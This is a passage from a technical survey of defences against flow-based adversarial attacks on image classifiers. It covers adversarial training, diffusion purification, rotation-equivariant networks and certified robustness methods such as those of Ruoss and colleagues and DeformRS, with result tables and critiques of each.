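For flows alone, recomputing the weights makes a clear difference only on MNIST; the benefit is in clean accuracy. With training noise at twice the usual strength on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 56.39% with equal weights, compared with 91.43% for an ordinary network. Recomputing the weights with $r = 3.5$ raised it to 82.64% and lowered the flow score by only about 2 points.

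### Adding flows to a trained network

Defenders may learn about flow attacks only after deploying a network. In their 2025 study, Dai and colleagues start from a WideResNet trained on L2 noise and fine-tune it for ten passes over the CIFAR-10 training set, with or without their penalty on how far an attack moves the logits. In the last row, each batch uses either flows or L2 noise, and the attack that currently does more damage is used more often.

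| Stage | Clean images | stAdv | L2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 training | 91.17% | 2.08% | 69.70% |
| then flows only | 80.89% | 54.50% | 45.45% |
| L2 training with penalty | 89.43% | 48.23% | 69.84% |
| then flows only, with penalty | 87.24% | 61.50% | 62.22% |
| then flows and noise, with penalty | 86.03% | 65.14% | 59.18% |

These are the highest accuracies under stAdv itself in this section, and the best combination lowers accuracy on clean images by about 5 points. The flow cap is probably half the one Jordan and colleagues used, so part of the improvement since 2019 comes from an easier test. The attacks ran directly on the defended networks but took only 20 steps. The doubts about the penalty from the previous section also apply here.

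The network also loses much of its robustness to flow attacks unless it keeps training on them. Without the penalty, accuracy under stAdv fell from 54.50% to 11.17% after the next round of fine-tuning, on L-infinity noise alone, and to 3.93% after a further round on recolouring. With the penalty, it was 25.77% after both rounds. Mixing the old attacks into each round worked better, leaving 44.81% without the penalty and 58.50% with it.

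### Training within an LPIPS bound

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to avoid listing attacks at all. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, allows any change to the pixel values as long as the LPIPS distance from the original stays below a bound $\epsilon$. The attacker looks for the image $x'$ that maximises

$$L(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big),$$

where $L$ is the best wrong label's logit minus the correct one's and $\phi$ is the list of scaled activations that LPIPS compares. The second term is zero inside the bound and grows outside it, and the attack adjusts $\lambda$ until the result stays within the limit. Training uses a faster version of the same search. No flow field appears anywhere. The hope is that a slightly warped image is close to its original by LPIPS, so that the training covers it anyway.

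The resulting network was tested on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks it had not been trained on: L2 noise, L-infinity noise, stAdv, recolouring and a JPEG-based attack. It classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against L2 noise and 0.5% for one trained against L-infinity noise. An image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so accuracy under stAdv alone must be at least 32.5%.

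The adaptive test for this defence is the LPIPS-bounded attack, which lowered the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy. That attack can change pixel values freely, so the result is weak evidence about flow attacks. The comparison with human judgements suggested that LPIPS exaggerates how visible a warp is. If it does, a given bound excludes some warps that are no more visible than the noise it allows. The network then trains on less warping, which could leave it less robust to flow attacks.

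*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) cites this method among defences against unseen attacks that suffer a significant drop in performance.

### Purification with a diffusion model

DiffPure, proposed in 2022, cleans the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures from noise in small steps. According to the survey *Diffusion Models* (2022), DiffPure adds a small amount of noise to the attacked image and then runs the diffusion model to restore a clean one. The diffusion model is trained without the classifier or any attacks, so a defender can put it in front of an existing classifier without retraining either model.

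It is unclear how well adding noise and then regenerating the image should work against flow attacks. The noise drowns out small changes to pixel values, and the generator fills in what a natural picture would have there. It should tend to repair a ragged edge, which looks unnatural, but a smooth warp leaves the picture looking natural, so nothing in it would lead the generator to straighten a line that was straight only in the original. Adding more noise would erase more of the warp, but also more of the detail that the classifier needs on clean images.

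Measuring how well the defence works is also difficult, because an adaptive attacker has to send gradients back through every step of the restoration. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that earlier attempts ran into trouble because gradients vanished or exploded, storing all the steps took a lot of memory, and each run added fresh random noise, so the gradient from one run poorly predicts the gradient from the next. It deals with these obstacles and reports successful attacks on purification defences.

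*ADBM* (2024) also finds that existing tests of DiffPure used weak adaptive attacks and may have given a false sense of security. Any accuracy from those early tests, under flows or noise, is best read as an upper bound that later attacks may have lowered. *ADBM* still uses purification, but replaces the general-purpose image generator with a diffusion model designed for purification. It reports better robustness than DiffPure under a more reliable adaptive attack, and much better robustness than adversarial training against attacks that are new to the defence.

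### Networks with built-in rotation symmetry

An ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so shifting the input shifts the features. Rotation-equivariant networks extend this to rotation, so turning a patch of the image also turns its features. This could help against smooth flows, because close to any one point a smooth flow is a shift plus a slight rotation and a slight stretch, and the network would already handle the shift and the rotation.

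Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether rotation-equivariant networks resist flow attacks. They ran stAdv directly on each network, with every wrong label as a target. G-CNNs and the G-ResNet handle quarter turns and mirror images, while H-Nets handle rotations by any angle. Networks tested on the same dataset had about the same number of weights.

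| Dataset | Network | Error on clean images | stAdv success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.68% | 92.6% |
| MNIST | H-Net | 0.69% | 77.7% |
| MNIST | G-CNN | 0.55% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ResNet | 8.9% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | G-ResNet | 6.1% | 83.1% |

These networks lose almost no accuracy on clean images, and the G-ResNet was more accurate than the ordinary one. But they give only slight protection. stAdv still succeeded on more than three quarters of its attempts on MNIST, and the symmetry made no difference on CIFAR-10. The gap between the datasets makes sense given how the flows differ. On MNIST, neighbouring pixels move almost together, so patches do rotate. The flows on CIFAR-10 are much rougher, and rotation symmetry doesn't help when neighbouring pixels move in different directions.

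Even the improvement on digits is hard to judge. Dumont and colleagues set the smoothness weight to 0.10, twice the value Xiao and colleagues used, and put no cap on displacement, so a failed attack shows only that fooling the network would have required a rougher flow than the penalty allowed. They don't report how large the successful flows were, and an attacker using a lower weight might do equally well against all three networks.

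*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) adds symmetry under scaling, which would cover part of the stretching that rotation symmetry does not. Its best design runs ordinary, rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant layers side by side. Without any adversarial training, this design was clearly more accurate under attack than a standard network, but that is a weak test because flow attacks fool standard networks almost every time.

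## Proving that no small flow changes the prediction

A failed attack doesn't show that a network is safe. ADef, for example, probably missed some flows that change the label within its 3-pixel limit on PGD-trained MNIST networks. A certificate is a proof, for one image and one network, that no flow within a stated limit changes the label. Robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a network's true robustness, and the share of images with a certificate is a lower bound, since a better proof method could raise it.

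Two methods certify a classifier's prediction against flows that can move each pixel separately. The first, published by Ruoss and colleagues in 2021, gives a strict proof about an ordinary network. The second, DeformRS by Alfarra and colleagues, averages a network's output over random displacements and proves, with high probability, that the averaged classifier keeps its label.

### The range each pixel can reach

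Ruoss and colleagues start by computing the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take when its displacement is at most $\delta$. Between four neighbouring pixels, the bilinear average has the form

$$A + Bv + Cw + Dvw,$$

where $(v, w)$ is the lookup point. With one coordinate fixed, this is a straight line in the other, so the extremes always lie on the boundary of the area that the lookup point can reach.

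If $\delta$ caps the horizontal and vertical components separately, that area is a square. For $\delta$ up to 1, checking nine points is then enough to find the extremes: the pixel's own position, the four points $\delta$ away along the axes, and the four corners. If $\delta$ caps the length of the displacement, as in ADef's measure, the area is a disc, and finding the extremes on its edge requires solving a fourth-degree equation.

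These ranges are exact for greyscale images, because every pixel has its own displacement and some permitted flow therefore produces any combination of values within the ranges. In colour images, a pixel's three channels share one displacement, so the ranges also include colours that no flow can produce. Ruoss and colleagues drew 10,000 random flows with $\delta = 1$ and found that the sampled values covered almost 99% of the computed ranges on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That test checks each value's range separately, so it doesn't measure how many impossible colours the ranges include.

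### A network small enough to check by hand

The next step passes the ranges through the network. Ruoss and colleagues demonstrate it on two neighbouring greyscale pixels, $x_0 = 0$ and $x_1 = 0.5$, with $\delta = 0.5$ and a smoothness limit of $\gamma = 0.25$ on the difference between their displacements. The pixels' ranges are 0 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.75. (The middle two pixels of a row with values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 have the same ranges.) The network has two hidden units,

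$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_0 - x_1 + 0.25), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_0 + b),$$

and its logits are $h_2 - h_1$ for the correct label and $-2h_1$ for the wrong one. The margin between them is therefore $h_1 + h_2$, and the proof succeeds if this is always positive.

In the first case, $b = 0.125$. The crudest method computes a range for each logit, which gives −0.375 to 0.875 for the correct label and −1 to 0 for the wrong one. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the prediction stays the same. The method does not account for $h_1$ appearing in both logits. DeepPoly, the faster of the two verifiers in the paper, does so by storing linear bounds for each unit and substituting them back until only pixel values remain. Since $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge x_1 - x_0 + 0.125$, the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125, which proves that the prediction cannot change.

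With $b = -0.125$, the same argument gives only −0.125, so the proof fails. The worst case combines the brightest possible $x_0$ with the darkest possible $x_1$. To get both, the attacker would have to move the first lookup point half a pixel to the right and the second half a pixel to the left. Those displacements differ by a whole pixel, four times the difference $\gamma$ allows.

Ruling this case out requires a link between pixel values and displacements. Writing $v$ and $w$ for the horizontal displacements of the two pixels, Ruoss and colleagues fit the linear bounds $x_0 \le 0.125 + 0.25v$ and $x_1 \ge 0.5 + 0.5w$. The margin is then at least

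$$0.25 + 0.5w - 0.25v.$$

On their own these bounds change nothing, because $v = 0.5$ and $w = -0.5$ still give −0.125. The smoothness limit adds $w - v \ge -0.25$, and so

$$0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25(w - v) \;\ge\; 0.25 - 0.125 - 0.0625 = 0.0625.$$

The margin is positive, so the proof succeeds. For a real network, a linear program searches for the worst case over all displacements at once.

Checking the cases by hand shows that the margin is at least 0.125 everywhere in the two ranges, so no flow with $\delta = 0.5$, smooth or not, changes the label. The earlier proof failed at −0.125 because its bound dropped $h_1$, which is large exactly where $h_2$ vanishes. An image without a certificate may therefore be one that an attacker can fool, or one on which the proof was too loose.

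### Certified shares on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The second verifier, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), represents this kind of network exactly but takes longer, and Ruoss and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes. The table gives the percentage of 100 test images per dataset that MILP certified. One network was trained on flows, and the others were trained with DiffAI, which makes proofs about additive noise easier. The limit on each component of a displacement, in pixels, is $\delta$.

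| $\delta$ | $\gamma$ | MNIST small, flow-trained | MNIST small, DiffAI | MNIST large, DiffAI | CIFAR-10 small, DiffAI | CIFAR-10 medium, DiffAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 97 | 91 | 91 | 47 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 56 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 99 | 95 | 95 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.4 | none | 89 | 76 | 84 | 38 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 91 | 84 | 90 | 46 | 51 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 98 | 92 | 90 | 67 | 57 |
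| 0.5 | none | 76 | 50 | 62 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85 | 69 | 79 | 47 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 88 | 91 | 89 | 53 | 47 |

The CIFAR-10 results are weaker than they look. The two CIFAR-10 networks classify only 42.60% and 43.57% of clean test images correctly, yet the table reports certificates for up to 70% of images. The percentages must therefore exclude misclassified images. If so, the 56% in the first row is about 24% of all test images.

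A smaller $\gamma$ raises the shares because it shrinks the set of flows that the proof has to cover. At $\delta = 0.5$, the share for the small DiffAI network on MNIST rises from 50% to 91%, but with $\gamma = 0.01$ the remaining flows are close to shifts of the whole digit. The middle rows, with $\gamma = 0.1$, are more informative about deformations that an attacker might use.

The choice of verifier can affect the share of digits certified more than the choice of network does. At $\delta = 0.5$ with no smoothness limit, DeepPoly certified none of the digits on the flow-trained network, while MILP certified 76%, so the network was more robust than DeepPoly could show. On the small DiffAI network, DeepPoly certified 40% and MILP 50%. DiffAI training evidently makes a network easier to verify.

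On greyscale images without a smoothness limit, the ranges and the MILP are exact, so if the solver finishes without finding a proof, a flow that fools the network must exist. Ruoss and colleagues point to a digit on which their attack failed at $\delta = 0.3$ even though such a flow exists.

### Running time

Without the smoothness limit, DeepPoly took an average of 0.1 to 26 seconds per image on these networks, and MILP took 2 to 276 seconds. With the limit, the longest averages rose to about 200 seconds for DeepPoly and 470 for MILP.

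The largest network was a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 108,000 neurons. At $\delta = 0.4$, MILP certified 87% of images without a smoothness limit, taking 446 seconds per image, and 89% with $\gamma = 0.1$, taking 1,168 seconds per image. This network's clean accuracy was only 27.70%.

Ruoss and colleagues didn't try to certify ImageNet networks because ordinary ones are not provably robust and adversarially trained ones had very low accuracy. Image size isn't the main obstacle, since computing the pixel ranges for an ImageNet photograph takes at most 0.02 seconds and computing the linear bounds takes about four minutes.

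### Averaging over random displacements

DeformRS builds on randomized smoothing, a method that certifies a classifier against additive noise by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the image. Alfarra and colleagues randomise the displacements instead. If $p$ is the list of all pixel positions, $I(x, p)$ the image resampled at those positions, and $f$ a network that outputs class probabilities, the smoothed classifier is

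$$\hat g(x, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[f(I(x,\, p + \epsilon))\big].$$

Let $p_A$ be the average probability of its top class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The label then stays the same for every flow field $\psi$ that satisfies

$$\|\psi\|_1 \le \lambda\,(p_A - p_B) \quad\text{or}\quad \|\psi\|_2 \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The first bound applies when each random displacement component is uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and the second applies when it is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With those two probabilities and $\sigma = 1.6$ pixels, the L2 radius is 3.7 pixels.

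The proof doesn't depend on how the network works. Adding $\psi$ to the positions shifts the distribution of random fields by $\psi$. If $\psi$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the original and shifted distributions overlap almost completely, so the averages over them can't be far apart.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Alfarra and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 random fields per image and accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 outputs agree, the proven lower limit on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8$\sigma$.

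The results for general flow fields use the Gaussian version. The table gives the percentage of all test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the stated L2 radius.

| Dataset | $\sigma$ (pixels) | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 5 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 | 95.41 | 90.18 | 31.02 | 0 |
| MNIST | 4.2 | 23.04 | 16.96 | 6.79 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 75.83 | 69.48 | 46.90 | 0 |
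| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.18 | 54.45 | 49.02 | 40.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4 | 50.69 | 49.69 | 46.80 | 41.83 |

In the last row, random displacements with a standard deviation of 14.4 pixels scatter a 32-pixel image almost completely, yet the classifier is still right about half the time. It is probably recognising pictures by their colours, which Alfarra and colleagues also suggest as an explanation for the large radii on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits have no colours, and accuracy on them collapses once the displacements are a few pixels long. A certificate from a classifier that hardly uses shape is valid, but the classifier's clean accuracy is much lower.

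### An L2 radius divided among a thousand pixels

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of every pixel's squared displacement. If each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image moves by one pixel, the norm is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. A radius of 5 therefore covers uniform shifts of only 5/32 = 0.16 pixel, and a radius of 10 covers 0.31 pixel. Fewer than half of the images reach a radius of 5 at any setting in the table.

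The L1 bound is tighter still. A one-pixel horizontal shift has an L1 norm of 1,024, while the certified radius cannot exceed $\lambda$. Even with random displacements of up to 16 pixels, half the image's width, the certificate would cover a uniform shift of at most 0.016 pixel.

Alfarra and colleagues call this the curse of dimensionality and accept that their general certificates cover only imperceptible deformations. They illustrate it with a two-pixel shift and give its norm as $\sqrt{2MN}$ on an image of $M$ by $N$ pixels. But the squared displacements sum to $4MN$, so the norm is $2\sqrt{MN}$, which is 64 on CIFAR-10 instead of 45. The problem is therefore slightly worse than they state.

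This is less severe for digits than these numbers suggest, because displacements in flat areas have no effect. A field with a much smaller norm can therefore produce the same warped image. For a white bar 20 pixels tall on a black 28-by-28 background, shifting the whole image sideways by 0.75 pixel takes a field with a norm of 21, but displacing only the 40 pixels along the bar's sides produces the same picture with a norm of 4.7. With $\sigma = 1.4$ pixels, 60% of MNIST images have a radius of at least 4 and 31% have a radius of at least 5. Photographs have texture nearly everywhere, so leaving out flat areas reduces the norm less.

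### Randomising a few cosine waves

The same theorem holds when the random noise acts on the parameters of a formula for the field. In the cosine version, Alfarra and colleagues keep the four lowest-frequency waves for each displacement component, leaving eight coefficients. The radius then limits the length of a vector of these eight coefficients instead of one with 2,048 independent displacement components.

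With $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed classifier reaches a radius of 0.2 on 91.66% of MNIST images and 66.45% of CIFAR-10 images. The best CIFAR-10 setting reaches 69.47% at that radius, although the paper's main text gives 80%.

The paper doesn't make clear how the waves are scaled, which determines how far such a coefficient moves the pixels. If a coefficient is the height of its wave in coordinates from −1 to 1, a radius of 0.2 allows a CIFAR-10 image to shift by 3.2 pixels, which corresponds to a field with an L2 norm of about 102. The usual energy-preserving scaling would make the same shift 32 times smaller. The first reading fits the results better. At $\sigma = 0.6$, only 62.78% of CIFAR-10 images reach a radius of 0.1. Under the energy-preserving scaling, the smooth movements would be about half a pixel, which shouldn't hurt a network's performance that much.

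The cosine certificates thus cover long flows if the flows are very smooth. They don't cover a flow that shuffles pixels along an edge, which is how stAdv often succeeds on photographs. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) used DeformRS to test whether certified robustness carries over to new kinds of images. It also covered only parametric deformations: rotation, translation, scaling, affine maps and the cosine version.

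### When the defender has only the warped image

The DeformRS theorem compares $\hat g(x, p)$ with $\hat g(x, p + \psi)$. In both, the classifier resamples the original image $x$ once, with the random displacement added to any displacement from the attacker. A defender under attack receives only the warped image $x'$, so they can only compute $\hat g(x', p)$, which resamples an image the attacker has already resampled.

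In the theorem, pixel $p$ takes its value from the original at $p + \psi(p) + \epsilon(p)$. With the defender's lookup, the value instead comes from roughly $p + \epsilon(p) + \psi(p + \epsilon(p))$, which uses the attacker's displacement at a different pixel. The second resampling also adds blur.

Suppose an image consists of one-pixel black and white stripes. If the attacker shifts them by half a pixel, every pixel of $x'$ away from the borders becomes the same grey, and no further displacement restores the stripes. The classifier in the theorem still has the original image, so its input has strong stripes whenever the attacker's shift and the random displacement add up to nearly a whole number of pixels. It could assign high confidence to the right label while the defender's classifier receives only uniform grey.

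So the theorem doesn't cover a defender who receives only the warped image. In an appendix, Alfarra and colleagues describe their setting as more relaxed than that of methods that certify the altered input itself. They argue that their setting is relevant when an adversary controls the parameters of a simulator or an image generator. The proofs by Ruoss and colleagues do cover a defender who receives only the warped image, because they concern the network's output on that image.

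Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) had already worked on this problem for rotations and translations in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. They distinguish two guarantees. The distributional guarantee comes from testing on known originals and gives the share of images that withstand the attack. The individual guarantee is that the unseen original of a single incoming image has the same label as that image. For additive noise, one proof gives both guarantees, since a ball around the altered image also contains the original. This doesn't hold for rotation with interpolation, because rotating a picture back doesn't restore it.

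To correct for this, they bound the L2 difference $E$ between two successive warps and the single warp that combines them. They then average the predictions of a classifier that is provably unaffected by additive changes of length $E$. For the individual guarantee, they compute ranges that cover every original image that could have produced the received one, and use the largest $E$ among them. They certified half of their test images from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, against rotations of up to 30 degrees.

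Nobody seems to have extended this remedy to free flows. Doing so would be difficult, because even the mildest setting of DeformRS displaces neighbouring pixels independently by more than a pixel, and $E$ would be large.

### Certificates since 2022

Later work on smoothing has mostly stayed with transformations that combine neatly. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, require a transformation to be "resolvable", which means that applying it twice equals applying it once with some other parameters:

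$$\phi(\phi(x, \alpha), \beta) = \phi(x, \gamma(\alpha, \beta)).$$

(Here $\gamma$ is a function that combines the parameters, unrelated to the smoothness limit.) They certified 49% of ImageNet images against translations of up to 56 pixels in each direction. A per-pixel flow with bilinear resampling generally fails the condition, as the stripes show. Rotation and scaling also fail the condition, but *TSS* (2020) handles them by bounding the interpolation error.

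Strict proofs for warps with few parameters have also become much faster. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) made the bounds fast enough to compute during training and certified networks on whole test sets of 10,000 images. They prefer strict proofs for safety-critical uses because a smoothed classifier can wrongly certify an image and may need up to 10,000 network evaluations for each prediction.

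Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, certified 98 of 100 MNIST digits against all rotations of up to 30 degrees in 0.40 seconds per image. An earlier method needed 211 seconds for the same result. They certified 65% on CIFAR-10 against rotations of up to 10 degrees and 18% on Tiny ImageNet against rotations of up to 5 degrees, with a network that had no geometric training.

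A rotation of 30 degrees moves the corners of a digit image by almost 10 pixels, yet it is much easier to certify than free displacements of half a pixel because it has only one parameter, the angle. Cohen and colleagues split the 60-degree range into 60 pieces, bound each pixel's value in every piece with one line above and one below, and certify the pieces one at a time. A flow on a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 components, and halving the range of each would leave $2^{2048}$ pieces.

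The newest strict proofs add other kinds of movement. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers combinations of geometric and brightness changes in systems that steer by camera. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) covers the distortions that arise when a camera moves in front of a flat surface such as a road sign. Each distortion has at most six parameters, which describe how the camera's position and angle change.

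One line of theory does deal with general smooth fields. Scattering networks compute features with fixed filters, and *Riesz feature representation* (2023) restates a theorem by Mallat about them. If $\Phi$ is the feature map and $L_\tau f$ is the image $f$ warped by a field $\tau$, then

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau f) - \Phi(f)\| \le C\,\|f\|\,\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty,$$

so the features change in proportion to the steepest change in the flow between nearby points. A uniform shift doesn't change them at all. This could become a certificate for a classifier built on such features, but only with a known and reasonably small constant $C$, and the theorem is a statement about stability in general. For free flows on ordinary networks, the methods of 2021 and 2022 still seem to be the only ones.

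### Certified flows and the flows that attacks use

The certified displacements are shorter than those in most attacks, by a factor that depends on the dataset and the measure.

Alaifari and colleagues reported that the longest displacement in a successful ADef flow on MNIST averaged 1.20 and 1.08 pixels on two ordinary networks. Ruoss and colleagues also certified their small DiffAI network with no smoothness limit and a cap on the length of each displacement, which is ADef's measure. MILP certified 95% of digits at 0.3 pixel, 74% at 0.5, 33% at 0.7 and 13% at 0.9. The 0.9-pixel cap, at which few digits were certified, is just below the length that ADef typically needs and well below its limit of 3 pixels.

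On CIFAR-10, the largest certified cap is 0.5 pixel in each direction, while Jordan and colleagues let their attack move pixels by up to 1.6. At the smaller cap of 0.3 pixel used in *Joint Adversarial Training*, a flow-trained network kept 70.8% accuracy under attack. The best certified result at about that size is the 24% above, converted to a share of all images. Most of this difference comes from the networks, since the certifiable ones misclassified more than half of the clean images.

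The gap can disappear when flows are measured by total L2 length. Xiao and colleagues' flows on CIFAR-10 moved each pixel by about 0.04 pixel on average, if their unit is coordinates, for a total length of about 1.4. DeformRS certifies roughly 70% to 75% of images at that radius, if the defender still has the original. But those flows were just long enough to fool undefended networks, and an attacker facing a smoothed classifier could use longer ones. Jordan and colleagues' cap allows a total length of up to 72, seven times the largest radius in the DeformRS results.

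There are no published ImageNet certificates for free flows from either method, although ADef needed its shortest displacements there, averaging 0.60 and 0.56 pixels. Alfarra and colleagues report ImageNet results only for warps with a few parameters. For example, they certify 39% of images against rotations of up to 10 degrees.
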